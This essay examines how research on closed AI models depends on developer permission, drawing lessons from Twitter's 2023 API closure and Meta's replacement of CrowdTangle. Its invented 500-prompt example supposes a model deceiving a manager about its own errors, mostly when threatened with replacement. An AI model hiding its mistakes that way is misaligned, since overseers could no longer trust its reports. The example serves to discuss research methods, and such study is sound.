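# What research on closed AI models can learn from lost platform data and proprietary instruments

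## Why outside research on closed AI models depends on company permission

A closed model is an AI model whose developer keeps its weights private. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed. Outsiders use a closed model through a service the developer runs, on terms the developer sets and can change. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can store a copy and keep running it whatever the developer does later.

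Outside scientists still study closed models because these are often the most capable models and the ones the public uses. Some of this work measures skill, and some looks for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that goes against what developers or users intend, such as deceiving the person who gave the task. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, reviewed 74,029 papers on natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text and speech. They found a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic in 20,575 of them, and in nearly half of those published since 2023. OpenAI's models appear in 95% of the 20,575, so one company's decision about pricing or retiring a model affects a large part of the field at once.

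### How an experiment runs

Researchers usually write a program to send their questions to a model, rather than typing them one by one into a chat window. The program uses the company's API (application programming interface), which lets programs request data or model outputs from the company's servers. Each request names a model, includes a prompt and sets a few options, such as how random the choice of words is. The company runs the model on its computers, returns a reply and charges for the text. The researcher's program saves the reply and sends the next prompt.

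Some of the model names that researchers can use in a request refer to a snapshot, a dated version such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 that the developer says will stay the same for as long as it is offered. Other names refer to whichever version is current. In its *Changelog* for 24 November 2026, OpenAI describes "chat-latest" as the newest model available in ChatGPT and warns that the snapshot behind it will change regularly, so a team that used this name in October and again in December may well have studied two models. Only 14% of the closed-model mentions that Dong and colleagues collected give an exact snapshot.

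Even with an exact snapshot, a researcher does not know everything that produced the reply. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) note that the service may also include a hidden system prompt (instructions that the developer places before the user's words), output filters, web search and sometimes further models. They conclude that an outsider cannot reliably attribute a behaviour to the language model itself. For example, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June 2026, have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. When these detect a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over.

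When the experiment ends, the researcher has the prompts, replies, scores and, if they were careful, a log of dates and settings, but the company still holds the model and everything it had added around it.

### Five hundred prompts: an invented example

In an invented example, a team wants to know whether a model hides its own mistakes. The team writes 500 prompts in which the model plays a bookkeeping assistant, sees in the records that it has made an error, and must report to a manager. It sends each prompt once to a dated snapshot of the model. Two readers mark a reply as deceptive if it contradicts the records the model has seen. They mark 60 replies, or 12%, as deceptive. If the prompts are a fair sample of such situations, that result is consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 15%.

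A second team has doubts. It can ask for the 500 saved replies and go through them again, which is reanalysis: checking a study by analysing its saved data again. Or it can send the prompts to the same snapshot and score what comes back, which is replication: checking a study by collecting new data with the same method. (Usage varies. Dong and colleagues say "reproducibility" for re-running the original experiment.)

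The second team can learn a lot from reanalysis. It might decide that 15 of the 60 replies show muddled arithmetic rather than deceit, which would lower the deception rate to 9%. It might also find deceptive replies that the first readers missed among the other 440, or notice that most of the 60 came from prompts in which the manager threatens to replace the assistant. But the team would need new replies from the model to learn whether the deception would stop without the threat, whether the model would confess if the manager asked twice, or whether the same prompt would give the same answer tomorrow.

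While the company still serves the model, researchers can easily get fresh replies, which are useful. *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs* (2026) reports that when an earlier experiment on a hosted model was rerun in a later period with newly generated games, the model again scored worse than its matched comparator. The paper leaves open whether the result would hold under other model names, and the invented team would need to be equally careful about extending its own results to them.

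Even if nobody could ever collect new replies, the 60 existing ones would still show that this system could deceive a manager on the days they were collected. Michaelov and colleagues accept a closed model as sufficient for such an existence proof. For claims about how a model generally behaves or how it compares with another, they consider a closed model adequate only in principle, because researchers need assurance that the version will stay fixed and available. Without the weights, researchers cannot explain the deception from the model's internal workings.

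### Four ways to lose the model

The company can prevent the second team from replicating the study by withdrawing the model, changing it without notice, pricing it out of reach, or barring such tests in its terms of use. The second team can still reanalyse the model's saved replies, provided that the first team kept them and will share them. If the first team published only the figure of 12%, the second team has nothing to reanalyse.

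The clearest loss occurs when a company withdraws a model snapshot, because requests to it fail and nobody can replicate earlier results. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study whose raw outputs survive, although ten of its fifteen models disappeared within about ten weeks of the last measurement. Some models had originally seemed unreachable, and the saved logs could not show whether the model, the provider or a time limit was to blame. Because those models had since been retired, the tests could not be rerun to find out.

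Social science has long dealt with studies that can't be repeated exactly. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) makes the comparison with crowdsourced coding, in which online workers label texts and nobody can recruit the identical workers again. A second team can still recruit other workers from a similar pool, and has some reason to expect similar labels. It is much less clear that one company's model can stand in for another's. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of whether harmful examples in a prompt lead a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. With the examples set out as demonstrations, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such answers 41% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.1 about 11%, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 never. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude were tested only in a small screening round, with 32 replies per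 condition, so a low rate in GPT-5.5 or Claude could have been missed, but their gap to Gemini is far too wide to be chance. A team that had lost access to Gemini and repeated the test on Claude would have learned almost nothing about whether the Gemini result was sound.

A silent update, a change to a system or instrument that its users aren't told about, does subtler damage because replication still seems to work. Say the second team sends the same 500 prompts and finds deception in 20 replies. Either the first team made a mistake or the model has changed, and the researchers can't tell which from the new replies. Grok 4 apparently changed this way in the autumn of 2025. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports that the scores it gave a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science through the web interface ranged from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75,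 and xAI had documented no new version. The mean through the API stayed at about 25, so researchers using the API would have seen no change.

How often the model behind an API changes depends on who runs the service. *Language Models as a Service* (2023) suggested storing a few answers and comparing them with later ones, but identical requests often produce slightly different results even when nothing has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) used statistics to account for this variation. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent a single letter to 189 API endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model), recorded the probabilities returned for the next word or word fragment, and looked for unusually large shifts. They flagged 37 suspected changes. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is decent evidence that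 OpenAI did not change those models during the study, and 34 affected open-weight models hosted by other companies. Users can avoid such changes by running their own copy of a model, but only if its weights are open. The ten providers studied did not include Anthropic or Google, and the method needs probabilities that most services do not return.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues present a later version that needs only the text of the reply. They also note that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 before anyone detected them. Neither method can identify what changed, and both need a baseline, so someone must have started monitoring the model by the time the first team ran its test.

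Companies can also alter only some replies. The first version of Fable 5's system card, quoted by Willison (2026), announced safeguards against requests to help build frontier language models. According to the card, these safeguards would reduce the model's effectiveness and "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic had disclosed the practice in a 319-page document, but a researcher measuring how well Fable 5 helps with AI development could not have told which replies the safeguards had weakened. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the company made the safeguards visible and apologised after protests.

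Price stops some teams from replicating a study, but perhaps more often it makes the replication smaller. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, a 2026 paper on how AI agents adapt when the rules of a task change, repeats a GPT-5.5 experiment on Claude Opus 4.8. Each full run cost substantially more on Claude, so the repeat has two full runs and a handful of partial ones. In the invented case, a second team that could afford only 50 prompts and found 6 deceptive replies would get the same 12%, but with a margin of error running from roughly 5% to 24%, too wide to confirm the original figure or do much to undermine it.

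A company's terms of use can forbid a test even while the company sells the model. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compares the terms of five AI companies and finds that all of them prohibit platform abuse, often including attempts to breach a model's guardrails. Tests for misaligned behaviour can come close to breaking these rules, since a researcher may have to push a model hard to learn what it will do under pressure. OpenAI's *Education Terms* forbid users to bypass "safety mitigations" and to extract output "automatically or programmatically". Read literally, the second rule would prohibit running the 500-prompt experiment from an education account. Dong and colleagues note that technical safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse also block legitimate researchers in those subjects. Researchers can replicate work blocked by terms or safeguards only if the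 company grants them an exemption.

### What to ask of each case

Five questions make it possible to compare such losses across fields.

1. What was lost? A company may take away the data, the measuring device, one function of it, or only the assurance that it has stayed the same.
2. With how much notice? OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but preview models may go after about two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of its periods. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Six months is enough to finish a replication already under way. It is of little use to a reader who first doubts the paper two years later.
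3. What could still be checked? Here the difference between reanalysis and replication does most of its work, and the answer often turns on what the original researchers had saved.
4. Who decided? Usually the company did, but a government can also cut off access, as the United States did with Fable 5 in 2026.
5. What restored access, if anything did? Payment, protest, a new law and a substitute source of data are all possible, and they tend to help different people. OpenAI, for example, says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date through its sales team, which turns a withdrawal into a matter of price.

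Social media research is the nearest precedent because it depended on company permission in almost the same way. Scholars collected posts through company APIs, under company terms. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes even scholars with no platform funding as dependent on the platforms' willingness to grant access. Twitter ended free API access in 2023. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) urged AI companies to protect good-faith researchers early, under the heading "Avoiding the Fate of Social Media Platforms".

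A platform's posts are a record of what people did, so a researcher who has downloaded them has the thing under study. But a closed model produces new behaviour each time someone runs it, which makes it closer to a proprietary instrument, meaning a measuring device, program or data service whose workings a company owns and may keep secret or change. Health researchers who use commercial wristbands, and earth scientists who once had to buy satellite images, have had to work out how far to rely on a measurement when they cannot inspect the device or afford to repeat the reading.

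## The end of free Twitter data for researchers, 2023

For about fifteen years, research on social media was largely research on Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022 and renamed X the following July. The company opened a free API in September 2006, six months after the site began. After rebuilding the API in 2020, it gave academics their own free version, which could search the full archive of public tweets. Dang, a Reuters reporter, puts the allowance at about 10 million tweets a month. Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don’t forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) gives the figure as 100 million, which probably refers to a separate free live stream of roughly 1% of all tweets. A researchers' letter reprinted there equates 10% of Twitter with a billion tweets a month, so 1% would be 100 million.

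*This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) reports that the free academic API returned almost every matching tweet for a wide variety of search terms. The older samples were less reliable. Even the "decahose", a low-cost feed of about 10% of all tweets, was not truly random, according to *The Gradual Disappearance of Twitter*, a researcher's essay on the closure.

Convenience explains much of Twitter's popularity with academics. *How I Stopped Worrying about the Twitter Archive* (2016) attributes it to the API, and explicitly not to the network's size or the quality of its data. Facebook was far larger but let outsiders see little, and it cut back its own API in 2018 after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of users' data. Academics also had a better reason to study Twitter. Josephine Lukito of the University of Texas points out in *Q&A*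 (2023), an interview with the *Columbia Journalism Review*, that politicians, journalists and other public figures were on it, so anyone studying them had to be there too.

Research Professional News' *Social media* notes that only about a fifth of people in France, Germany and Spain were active on Twitter, and quotes a Zurich researcher who thought that scholars had drawn too many general conclusions from it. Research on closed AI models relies on OpenAI in a similar way.

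### From February to June 2023

On 2 February 2023, Twitter's developer account announced that free access to the API would end a week later, on 9 February (Silicon Republic, *Twitter to end free access to its basic API*, 2023). After developers protested, the company moved the date to 13 February and announced a price of $100 a month for basic access (BetaNews, *Twitter reveals scant details of its controversial changes to API access*, 2023).

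Academics had expected to keep their free access. Over the weekend before the new deadline, they received an email saying that the $100 plan would replace the academic one as well. Twitter then postponed the deadline again, by "a few more days", and attributed the delay to enthusiasm for its plans. BetaNews' *Twitter delays the rollout of paid API access yet again* (2023) reports both the email and the delay.

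The few days became more than six weeks. In mid-March, *Twitter's $42,000-per-Month API Prices Out Nearly Everyone* (Stokel-Walker, 2023) reported the price of the large plans in WIRED. The company published its tiers on 29 March. A new free tier let programs post tweets but not read them, so it was useless for research. The company added a middle tier, Pro, later.

| Access | Monthly price | Tweets a month |
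|---|---|---|
| Academic API (until 2023) | free | about 10 million |
| Decahose (until 2023) | about $500 | about 1 billion |
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1 million |
| Enterprise | $42,000 to $210,000 | up to about 200 million |

The decahose price and the top Enterprise allowance are estimates based on a letter from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, an association of academics, journalists and civil society researchers. In the letter, which Nieman Lab reprinted, the Coalition said that the most expensive tier offered 80% fewer tweets than the decahose at about 400 times the price.

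Most academics could afford the $100-a-month tier, but it provided almost no data, and the tiers with enough data cost more than a typical project could pay. *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics* (Smith, Gould and Manley, 2025) mentions an earlier study of cities that used 11 million tweets. Collecting that many on one Pro subscription would take eleven months and cost $55,000. Akin Unver, a computational social scientist in Turkey, told Research Professional News that even paying users found chunks of data missing. He blamed the layoffs of most of the engineers who maintained the API.

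Twitter seems to have ended free access for financial reasons. A former employee told Dang that the company urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs after the takeover. The company said it was looking for new ways to serve academia but had offered no details by April.

Researchers lost access at different times. The Verge's *Twitter just closed the book on academic research* (2023) reported on 31 May that the company had begun cutting off users who did not pay. Andreas Küpfer, a political scientist at Darmstadt, was still downloading tweets through the academic API on 17 May, more than three months after the first deadline, and dates its suspension to June. Researchers had about four months in total to save what they could, but they only knew of a few days or weeks at a time, so nobody could have planned a data collection around the full period.

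Some researchers may also have lost data they already had. In late May the British newspaper *i* reported that Twitter had told certain researchers to delete everything they had collected through the decahose unless they took out an Enterprise contract. The Verge could not verify the report. If true, it affected the small number of institutions with decahose access, not the thousands of people who had used the academic API. *The Gradual Disappearance of Twitter* adds that the decahose terms apparently allowed such a demand all along, though nobody had expected the company to make it. Saving a copy is the usual protection against losing a source, but the right to keep these copies apparently depended on the contract with Twitter.

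### Scraping and the lawsuits

Without an API, researchers can still try scraping, which means collecting data automatically from public web pages, but X treats this as a breach of its terms of service. Digital Rights Foundation's *Limits on data scraping* reports that X has blocked internet addresses and suspended developer accounts in large numbers to stop unauthorised collection, and that it later changed its terms so that it could train its own AI on users' posts.

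In July 2023 X also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X accused it of obtaining data improperly and of making false claims about how X moderates content. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in March 2024, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. The institute had filed a brief against X's claims. X appealed. At a hearing in 2026 the appeal judges seemed sceptical of X's claims, and one doubted that a non-profit could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*.

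X has had more success in a second dispute, though only on a procedural point. It is suing the watchdog Media Matters in Ireland over an article that it calls defamatory, and a Californian judge had ordered it to stop. *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules* (Varona, 2025) reports that the appeal court lifted the order because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it. The court did not decide whether the article was defamatory, but Media Matters must go on defending itself in Ireland.

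Travis Brown, a software developer in Berlin, said in 2023 that he was suing X for closing his account after he published findings on far-right influence on the platform, as Silicon UK's *Study* reported.

A researcher deciding whether to scrape X in late 2023 knew that X had sued CCDH, but the ruling was still months away. Defending a lawsuit takes time and lawyers, even if the court dismisses it, and a university department or a doctoral student has less of both than a campaign group with donors.

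### Did the closure reduce research?

The broadest attempt to measure the effect is *RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues, 2024), which counts papers. The researchers searched academic databases for records in which "Twitter" appears near "data", "API" or "dataset". They excluded records containing the word "survey", which mostly removed studies that had used Twitter only to find participants. Then they checked at least 50 results from each database by hand and removed duplicates. Between 80% and 97% of the checked results used Twitter data, studied ways of collecting it or reviewed such work, so perhaps one record in eight does not belong in the total. The researchers did not search the full text, so they will have missed papers that mention Twitter only in their methods sections.

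The first version of *RIP Twitter API* found 27,453 studies and a fall of 13% in 2023. The revised version, from October 2025, extends the count to the end of 2024 and includes 33,306 studies. In this version, the number of papers grew by a median of 25% a year until 2022, rose by 0.6% in 2023, and fell by 13% in 2024 rather than 2023.

The first count probably showed a fall in 2023 because it stopped on 12 December, before the year was over and before the databases had fully indexed its last months. Once they had, the fall disappeared. The immediate drop reported in the 2024 preprint therefore looks like an artefact of the search date. The fall in 2024 may also shrink a little as databases add late records, but it is unlikely to disappear.

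The count stayed flat for a year and then fell, which is roughly what one would expect if the closure caused the decline, because papers take a year or more to write and publish. Many papers from 2023 and 2024 must also use tweets that researchers had already downloaded. The count therefore probably understates the loss so far, because it includes papers that didn't need working access, such as a 2024 paper on tweets from 2021.

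The size of the loss depends on how many papers would have been published if free access had continued. If the number had kept growing by 25% a year, there would have been 56% more papers in 2024 than in 2022. There were actually about 12% fewer, which is about 44% below that projection. But the 25% is the median annual growth over sixteen years, and the early years started from only a handful of papers, which makes fast growth easier. A mature field is unlikely to keep growing at that rate, so the 44% is better treated as an upper limit on the loss.

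Researchers' interest in Twitter may have been fading anyway. Smith and colleagues examined 1,409 urban research papers that used social media data, with Twitter the most common source at nearly 36%. They found that publication rates for social media data overall began to decline in 2021. The decline began even earlier for Twitter data and became steeper from 2022, before the February 2023 decision to end free API access. Smith and colleagues suggest both reduced access and waning interest as possible causes. Urban research is only one field, and its timing may be unusual because it often relies on location-tagged tweets. Still, the early decline is a good reason not to attribute the whole 13% drop to the API change.

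### What researchers said they had lost

Surveys give more direct evidence of the cause, because people can report why a project stopped. The Coalition ran its first survey in spring 2023, before the cut-off. Researchers listed more than 250 projects that the new prices would endanger. They also listed at least 76 long-term efforts that would end, such as dashboards and software for other researchers.

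By September some of those fears had come true. The Coalition surveyed 167 academic and civil society researchers at Reuters' request, and Dang reported that 30 projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to another platform. Another 47 were continuing, some with little prospect of new data. Most respondents who had cancelled or paused a study gave the API changes as the reason.

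In June 2024 Megan Brown, then one of the Coalition's organisers of help for affected researchers, presented survey results at a communication conference. *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (Bruns, 2024), a set of notes on her talk, reports 168 research groups, with some 60% of projects stalled, cancelled or moved. This is almost certainly the September survey, which had 167 respondents and 104 affected projects, or 62%. Lukito, who helped to run the September survey, served on the same small Coalition committee as Brown. She told CJR that researchers were turning mainly to Reddit, TikTok and YouTube, the same three platforms as in Bruns's notes. The two sets of figures should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

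According to Bruns's notes, over half of the researchers cancelled projects because they feared a lawsuit, but in Dang's report, 104 of the 167 researchers only named legal action as a worry. Since only 30 projects had been cancelled, the notes probably misreport that worry as a reason for cancelling.

The 60% figure does not describe the whole field. The Coalition sent its survey to its own members and to academic mailing lists, and people whose work had collapsed had more reason to answer than people who had moved on years before. The survey does show that the closure stopped or diverted at least a hundred or so projects, regardless of how the total number of published papers changes.

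The loss of free access disrupted several kinds of research. Tim Weninger at Notre Dame, who had been tracking information operations linked to China, told Dang that his team was now "flying blind". A study of child safety on X stalled. Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University that estimated whether an account was a bot, effectively stopped working. Musk had cited it when arguing about the number of bots on Twitter. Unver had promised the EU and the Turkish government studies based on API data, but neither budget covered the new prices. He switched to reading fewer accounts closely, which he expected to give different results. Only weeks before, in February 2023, he and other data scientists had used the API to help locate people missing after the earthquakes in Turkey, work that is useless if the data comes late.

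Some researchers saw a benefit in the dispersal, because it forced them to look at platforms they had neglected. Bruns partly agrees but observes that researchers still mostly went where data was available. Some of the new platforms also soon became harder to study. Reddit, for example, began charging for most uses of its API the same year.

EU law has since required X to handle researchers' requests for data, and a case over this led to a fine and, in 2026, commitments from the company. Applying was unpopular at first. In the separate survey behind *Post-Post-API Age*, which had 180 responses, 15 people said they had not applied to X because they found the process problematic, more than for any other platform.

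### Rehydration, or how old studies became uncheckable

The closure also affected studies that had already been published, because of how researchers had shared their data.

Twitter's rules let researchers publish the ID numbers of tweets, but only small amounts of their text. To check a study, a second team downloaded the IDs and ran a program that sent each one to the API, a process researchers call rehydration. If the tweet still existed, the API returned its text, author, date, and current number of likes and retweets. The restriction served Twitter's commercial interest, but it also benefited users, who could expect a tweet they deleted to drop out of later copies of the dataset.

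Tweet datasets also shrank, and Küpfer (2024), in *Nonrandom Tweet Mortality and Data Access Restrictions*, measured by how much. He first looked at 50 papers in leading political science journals that analysed the content of tweets. Sixty per cent had shared neither tweet IDs nor text, so nobody could check them without the authors' help, and another 20% had shared only IDs. The remaining 20% had published the text, technically against Twitter's rules, and other researchers could still properly reanalyse only those papers.

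Küpfer then tried to recover up to 10,000 tweets from each of the 16 papers with usable IDs. He recovered an average of 78% for ordinary subjects and 36% for sensitive ones, such as hate speech, disinformation and bots. The papers in both groups dated on average from 2020, so the age of the datasets does not explain the gap.

Losing a fifth of the tweets may do little harm if the losses are roughly random. Küpfer cites earlier work on general topics in which fewer than 70% of tweets survived and the text was still representative. To test a bad case, he tried to repeat Taegyoon Kim's study of violent political tweets around the 2020 American election. Kim had shared 215,923 tweet IDs, but in November 2022 the API returned only 35,552 tweets, or 16%.

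The recovered tweets were a poor guide to the lost ones. Over half of the lost tweets came from accounts that Twitter had suspended, as one would expect for violent threats. In the comparison by party, Republicans received 69% of the mentions of politicians in Kim's data, but only about half in the recovered tweets. The peak around the storming of the Capitol in January 2021 no longer appeared as it had. Kim had also found that violent tweets targeted women more, other things being equal, but this effect was close to zero in the recovered tweets. When Küpfer reweighted the sample to restore the original balance of party and gender, the estimate for women was again statistically indistinguishable from Kim's, though the margins of error were wide. The failed replication was therefore not evidence against Kim, because it resulted from Twitter's moderation of the tweets in the meantime.

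All of this happened while the API was still free. After the closure, even the partial check cost money. If each lookup counts against the monthly allowance, recovering perhaps a sixth of the tweets on Kim's list would now take 22 months on the Basic plan, or one month and $5,000 on Pro. In *From (almost) open to heavily restricted data access*, Golland, Watteler and colleagues (2026) collected Twitter's sharing conditions from 2006 to 2023 and describe rehydration as no longer feasible. They also find that the conditions usually do not permit sharing full tweets, even for data collected under older rules, so researchers who kept full tweets usually cannot publish them now.

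A few partial remedies exist. While the academic API still worked, the German National Library asked researchers to help it archive all tweets in German, for use on its own premises or systems. Küpfer suggests publishing tweets in hashed form, scrambled by a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. Another team could then rerun the original program on the hashed tweets to check whether it produces the published numbers. But that team could not read the tweets to check whether they were rightly called violent, which is the more interesting question for a study of this kind.

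If an AI paper publishes its prompts but not the replies, its readers are in much the same position once the developer has withdrawn the model. A prompt, like a tweet ID, is a request that only one company could answer. It is more useful than an ID because readers can see what the researchers asked, decide whether the question was leading, and try it on another model. But it can also mislead them more easily. The API returns nothing for a missing tweet, so Küpfer could count the gaps and find out what had caused many of them. A later model will answer the old prompt fluently, and its reply will not show how the earlier model's would have differed.

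Research on closed models may lose evidence just as selectively. Twitter removed the tweets that Kim had studied, and a developer that reads about deception in its model has strong reason to train it out of the next one. If the next model then showed no deception, that would be no more evidence against the original study than Küpfer's recovered tweets were against Kim's.

Publishing the model's replies avoids the problem. AI researchers have fewer reasons to withhold replies than other researchers had to withhold tweets, because no member of the public wrote the replies or may want to withdraw them, and five hundred would fit in an email attachment.

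## Meta's replacement of CrowdTangle, 2024

Twitter offered academics no replacement when it ended free access, but Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did. On 14 August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a free tool for following public posts on both platforms, and directed researchers to the Meta Content Library. The library is better in some ways, but it covers different accounts, counts different things and has much stricter rules, so researchers could not simply use it to continue measurements they had made with CrowdTangle for years.

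Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur started CrowdTangle in the early 2010s for online activists. It succeeded only when they built a dashboard that showed publishers which Facebook posts were getting the most likes, comments and shares. Newsrooms used it partly to copy rivals' popular posts, according to Platformer's *How CrowdTangle predicted the future*. Facebook bought the company in November 2016 and made the tool free. Journalists, academics and election observers found it just as useful for spotting false stories while they were spreading. In 2020 Facebook gave election boards in every US state access to it, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* reports.

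CrowdTangle users could search public posts, follow lists of accounts, track a post's engagement in 15-minute steps and download the results. The tool covered only part of Facebook. *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020) reports that it included over 6 million pages and groups, among them all those with at least 100,000 followers or members and some smaller ones that users had asked Facebook to add. The paper warns that unreliable pages may be over-represented, because researchers who study unreliable news tend to request them. CrowdTangle also had no figures for reach, the number of people who saw a post, and it told users on a help page not to claim that a post had reached a certain number of people.

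### The dispute over popular posts

In 2020 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, set up a Twitter account that used CrowdTangle data to list the ten link posts from American Facebook pages with the most engagement each day. Right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino regularly dominated the list. Facebook executives objected that engagement was the wrong measure, and that the most popular news was much more centrist when measured by reach. They may have been right, but outsiders could not check because the company did not regularly publish data on reach.

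Some people at Facebook wanted to expand CrowdTangle, according to Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy*, but they lost. *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (Roose, 2021) describes a video call in April 2021 at which Silverman told dozens of employees that the company was breaking up their team. Facebook also stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users. Platformer dates this to 2022, while Social Media Lab's *A First Look at Meta's New Content Library and Content Library API* dates it to 2021.

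On 14 March 2024 Meta told CrowdTangle's remaining users that it would close the tool on 14 August, twelve weeks before the American presidential election. More than 170 people and organisations, including Silverman, signed an open letter asking Meta to keep it running until January 2025. In April the European Commission opened proceedings against Meta and said there was no adequate replacement. Meta added election dashboards for each EU country to CrowdTangle, then shut it down as scheduled.

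Meta gave CrowdTangle users five months' notice and a fixed closing date, which was far better than anything Twitter had offered. But the notice was only useful if users could get into the library before CrowdTangle closed. *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown* (Iyer, 2024) reports on a survey of 36 CrowdTangle users that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research ran in May 2024. Eleven had applied to the library, and four had access. The sample is too small to estimate an acceptance rate, and some of the other seven applicants may have got in later, but some users were still waiting with about three months left.

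### Meta's reasons

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, called CrowdTangle a "degrading tool" that showed only "a narrow cake slice of a cake slice". Meta wrote in its shutdown notice, *CrowdTangle*, that it designed the Meta Content Library to meet new legal duties to share data and its own privacy and security standards.

Clegg had a point about CrowdTangle's gaps, since the library includes comments, short videos and the number of views of each post, none of which CrowdTangle offered to the same extent. However, Engadget's *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool* quotes Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, who said that Facebook's own staff had trained academics to use CrowdTangle and had been enthusiastic about it. View counts also do not fully settle the argument about reach. According to Meta's *Frequently asked questions*,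 a post gains a view whenever it is fully on screen for a quarter of a second, and repeat appearances to the same account count again, so 300 views could come from 300 people or from 100 people who each saw the post three times.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges the largest platforms to give researchers public data. That duty explains why Meta built the library, but not why it closed CrowdTangle, since Meta could have run both tools. Even with the library in place, the Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that Meta, along with TikTok, was still in breach of the duty.

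Privacy is a better argument. Once a researcher has downloaded a post, the copy remains even if the person who wrote it deletes it from Facebook. Bruns and Vodden, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, take this concern seriously but think platforms have exaggerated it. They say that sharing data among academics has very rarely done real harm, and argue that some deleted posts, such as those of politicians and propaganda campaigns, should be kept for later study.

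Silverman called the timing of the closure "incredibly irresponsible", but he told Platformer that he was happy with the trade overall. He was happy because the new law also covered companies that had never offered any data, and researchers no longer had to rely on companies sharing data voluntarily, as Facebook once had.

### Who can use the library, and what is in it

Meta opened the library in November 2023 after a trial. Applicants must belong to a university or to a non-profit organisation whose main purpose or core activity is research. This excludes most journalists, because most newsrooms are businesses, though Meta gives access to the fact-checkers it works with. In a reply to US senators, Meta suggested that people who don't qualify could find a partner or use its Business Suite, which mostly helps advertisers understand their own audiences. Silverman considered journalists and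 civil society groups more important users than academics, because academics are slow. The academics who received Meta's data on the 2020 election published their first papers in July 2023.

The University of Michigan's social science archive, ICPSR, reviewed the early applications. Researchers who wanted to query the library with code needed ethics approval, their institution's signature and proof of technical skill, and some waited a month or longer. A French data centre, CASD, now reviews applications. Meta estimates that the review takes two to three weeks and that its own processing takes another two to three. Researchers can use the library for free in Meta's own computing environment.

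The library contains posts from public Facebook pages, groups and events, posts from Instagram business and creator accounts, and some material from Threads and WhatsApp channels. It includes personal accounts only if they are verified or have enough followers. Meta has lowered the follower minimum three times, according to its changelog.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how much these limits matter in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*. They used a sockpuppet, an account that a program operates as if it were an ordinary user, to browse Instagram's Explore feed, which recommends posts from strangers. The sockpuppet ran from July to November 2024 and concentrated on the American election. They then worked out how many of the recommended posts came from accounts below each minimum.

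| In force from | Minimum followers, personal Instagram accounts | Recommended posts from accounts below it |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 50,000 | not calculated |
| April 2024 | 25,000 | 49% |
| November 2024 | 1,000 | 11% |
| November 2025 | 100 | 2% |

Bekavac and Mayer conclude that researchers could get only about half of the Instagram posts that users saw. This probably understates what the library contained, because they seem to apply the follower minimum to every account, whereas Meta applied it only to personal accounts and always included small business accounts. The 49% figure is a better guide to what researchers cannot download, since Instagram accounts of every type still need 25,000 followers or verification before their posts can be downloaded.

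A uniform minimum also affects research on small countries more, because fewer accounts there have 25,000 followers. European researchers interviewed for *Post-Post-API Age* complained about this.

### How the clean room works

Researchers can search the library on a website and download posts by larger accounts as a spreadsheet file. On Facebook, larger accounts are pages with at least 15,000 followers or likes, and profiles that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers. Researchers who need posts by smaller accounts as data, or the full comments, have to use the API. Meta allows this only inside a clean room, a controlled computing environment where researchers can analyse a company's data but export only approved results.

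Using CrowdTangle's replacement was laborious at first. Bruns and Vodden describe logging in to a remote Windows machine, connecting from there to a remote Linux machine, and opening a notebook program to write code that queried Meta's database. This was exceptionally slow from outside the United States. Meta's newer version runs in a window in the researcher's own browser, which Bruns and Vodden consider a vast improvement.

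In either version, researchers can take out tables, charts, statistics and code, but not the posts themselves. In Meta's version, they may bring in software and machine learning models, but not their own data while they work with data from the API. Each researcher can retrieve up to 500,000 records in any seven days, and comments count toward that limit. The most commented post in Bekavac and Mayer's feed had about 3.2 million comments, more than six times the weekly limit.

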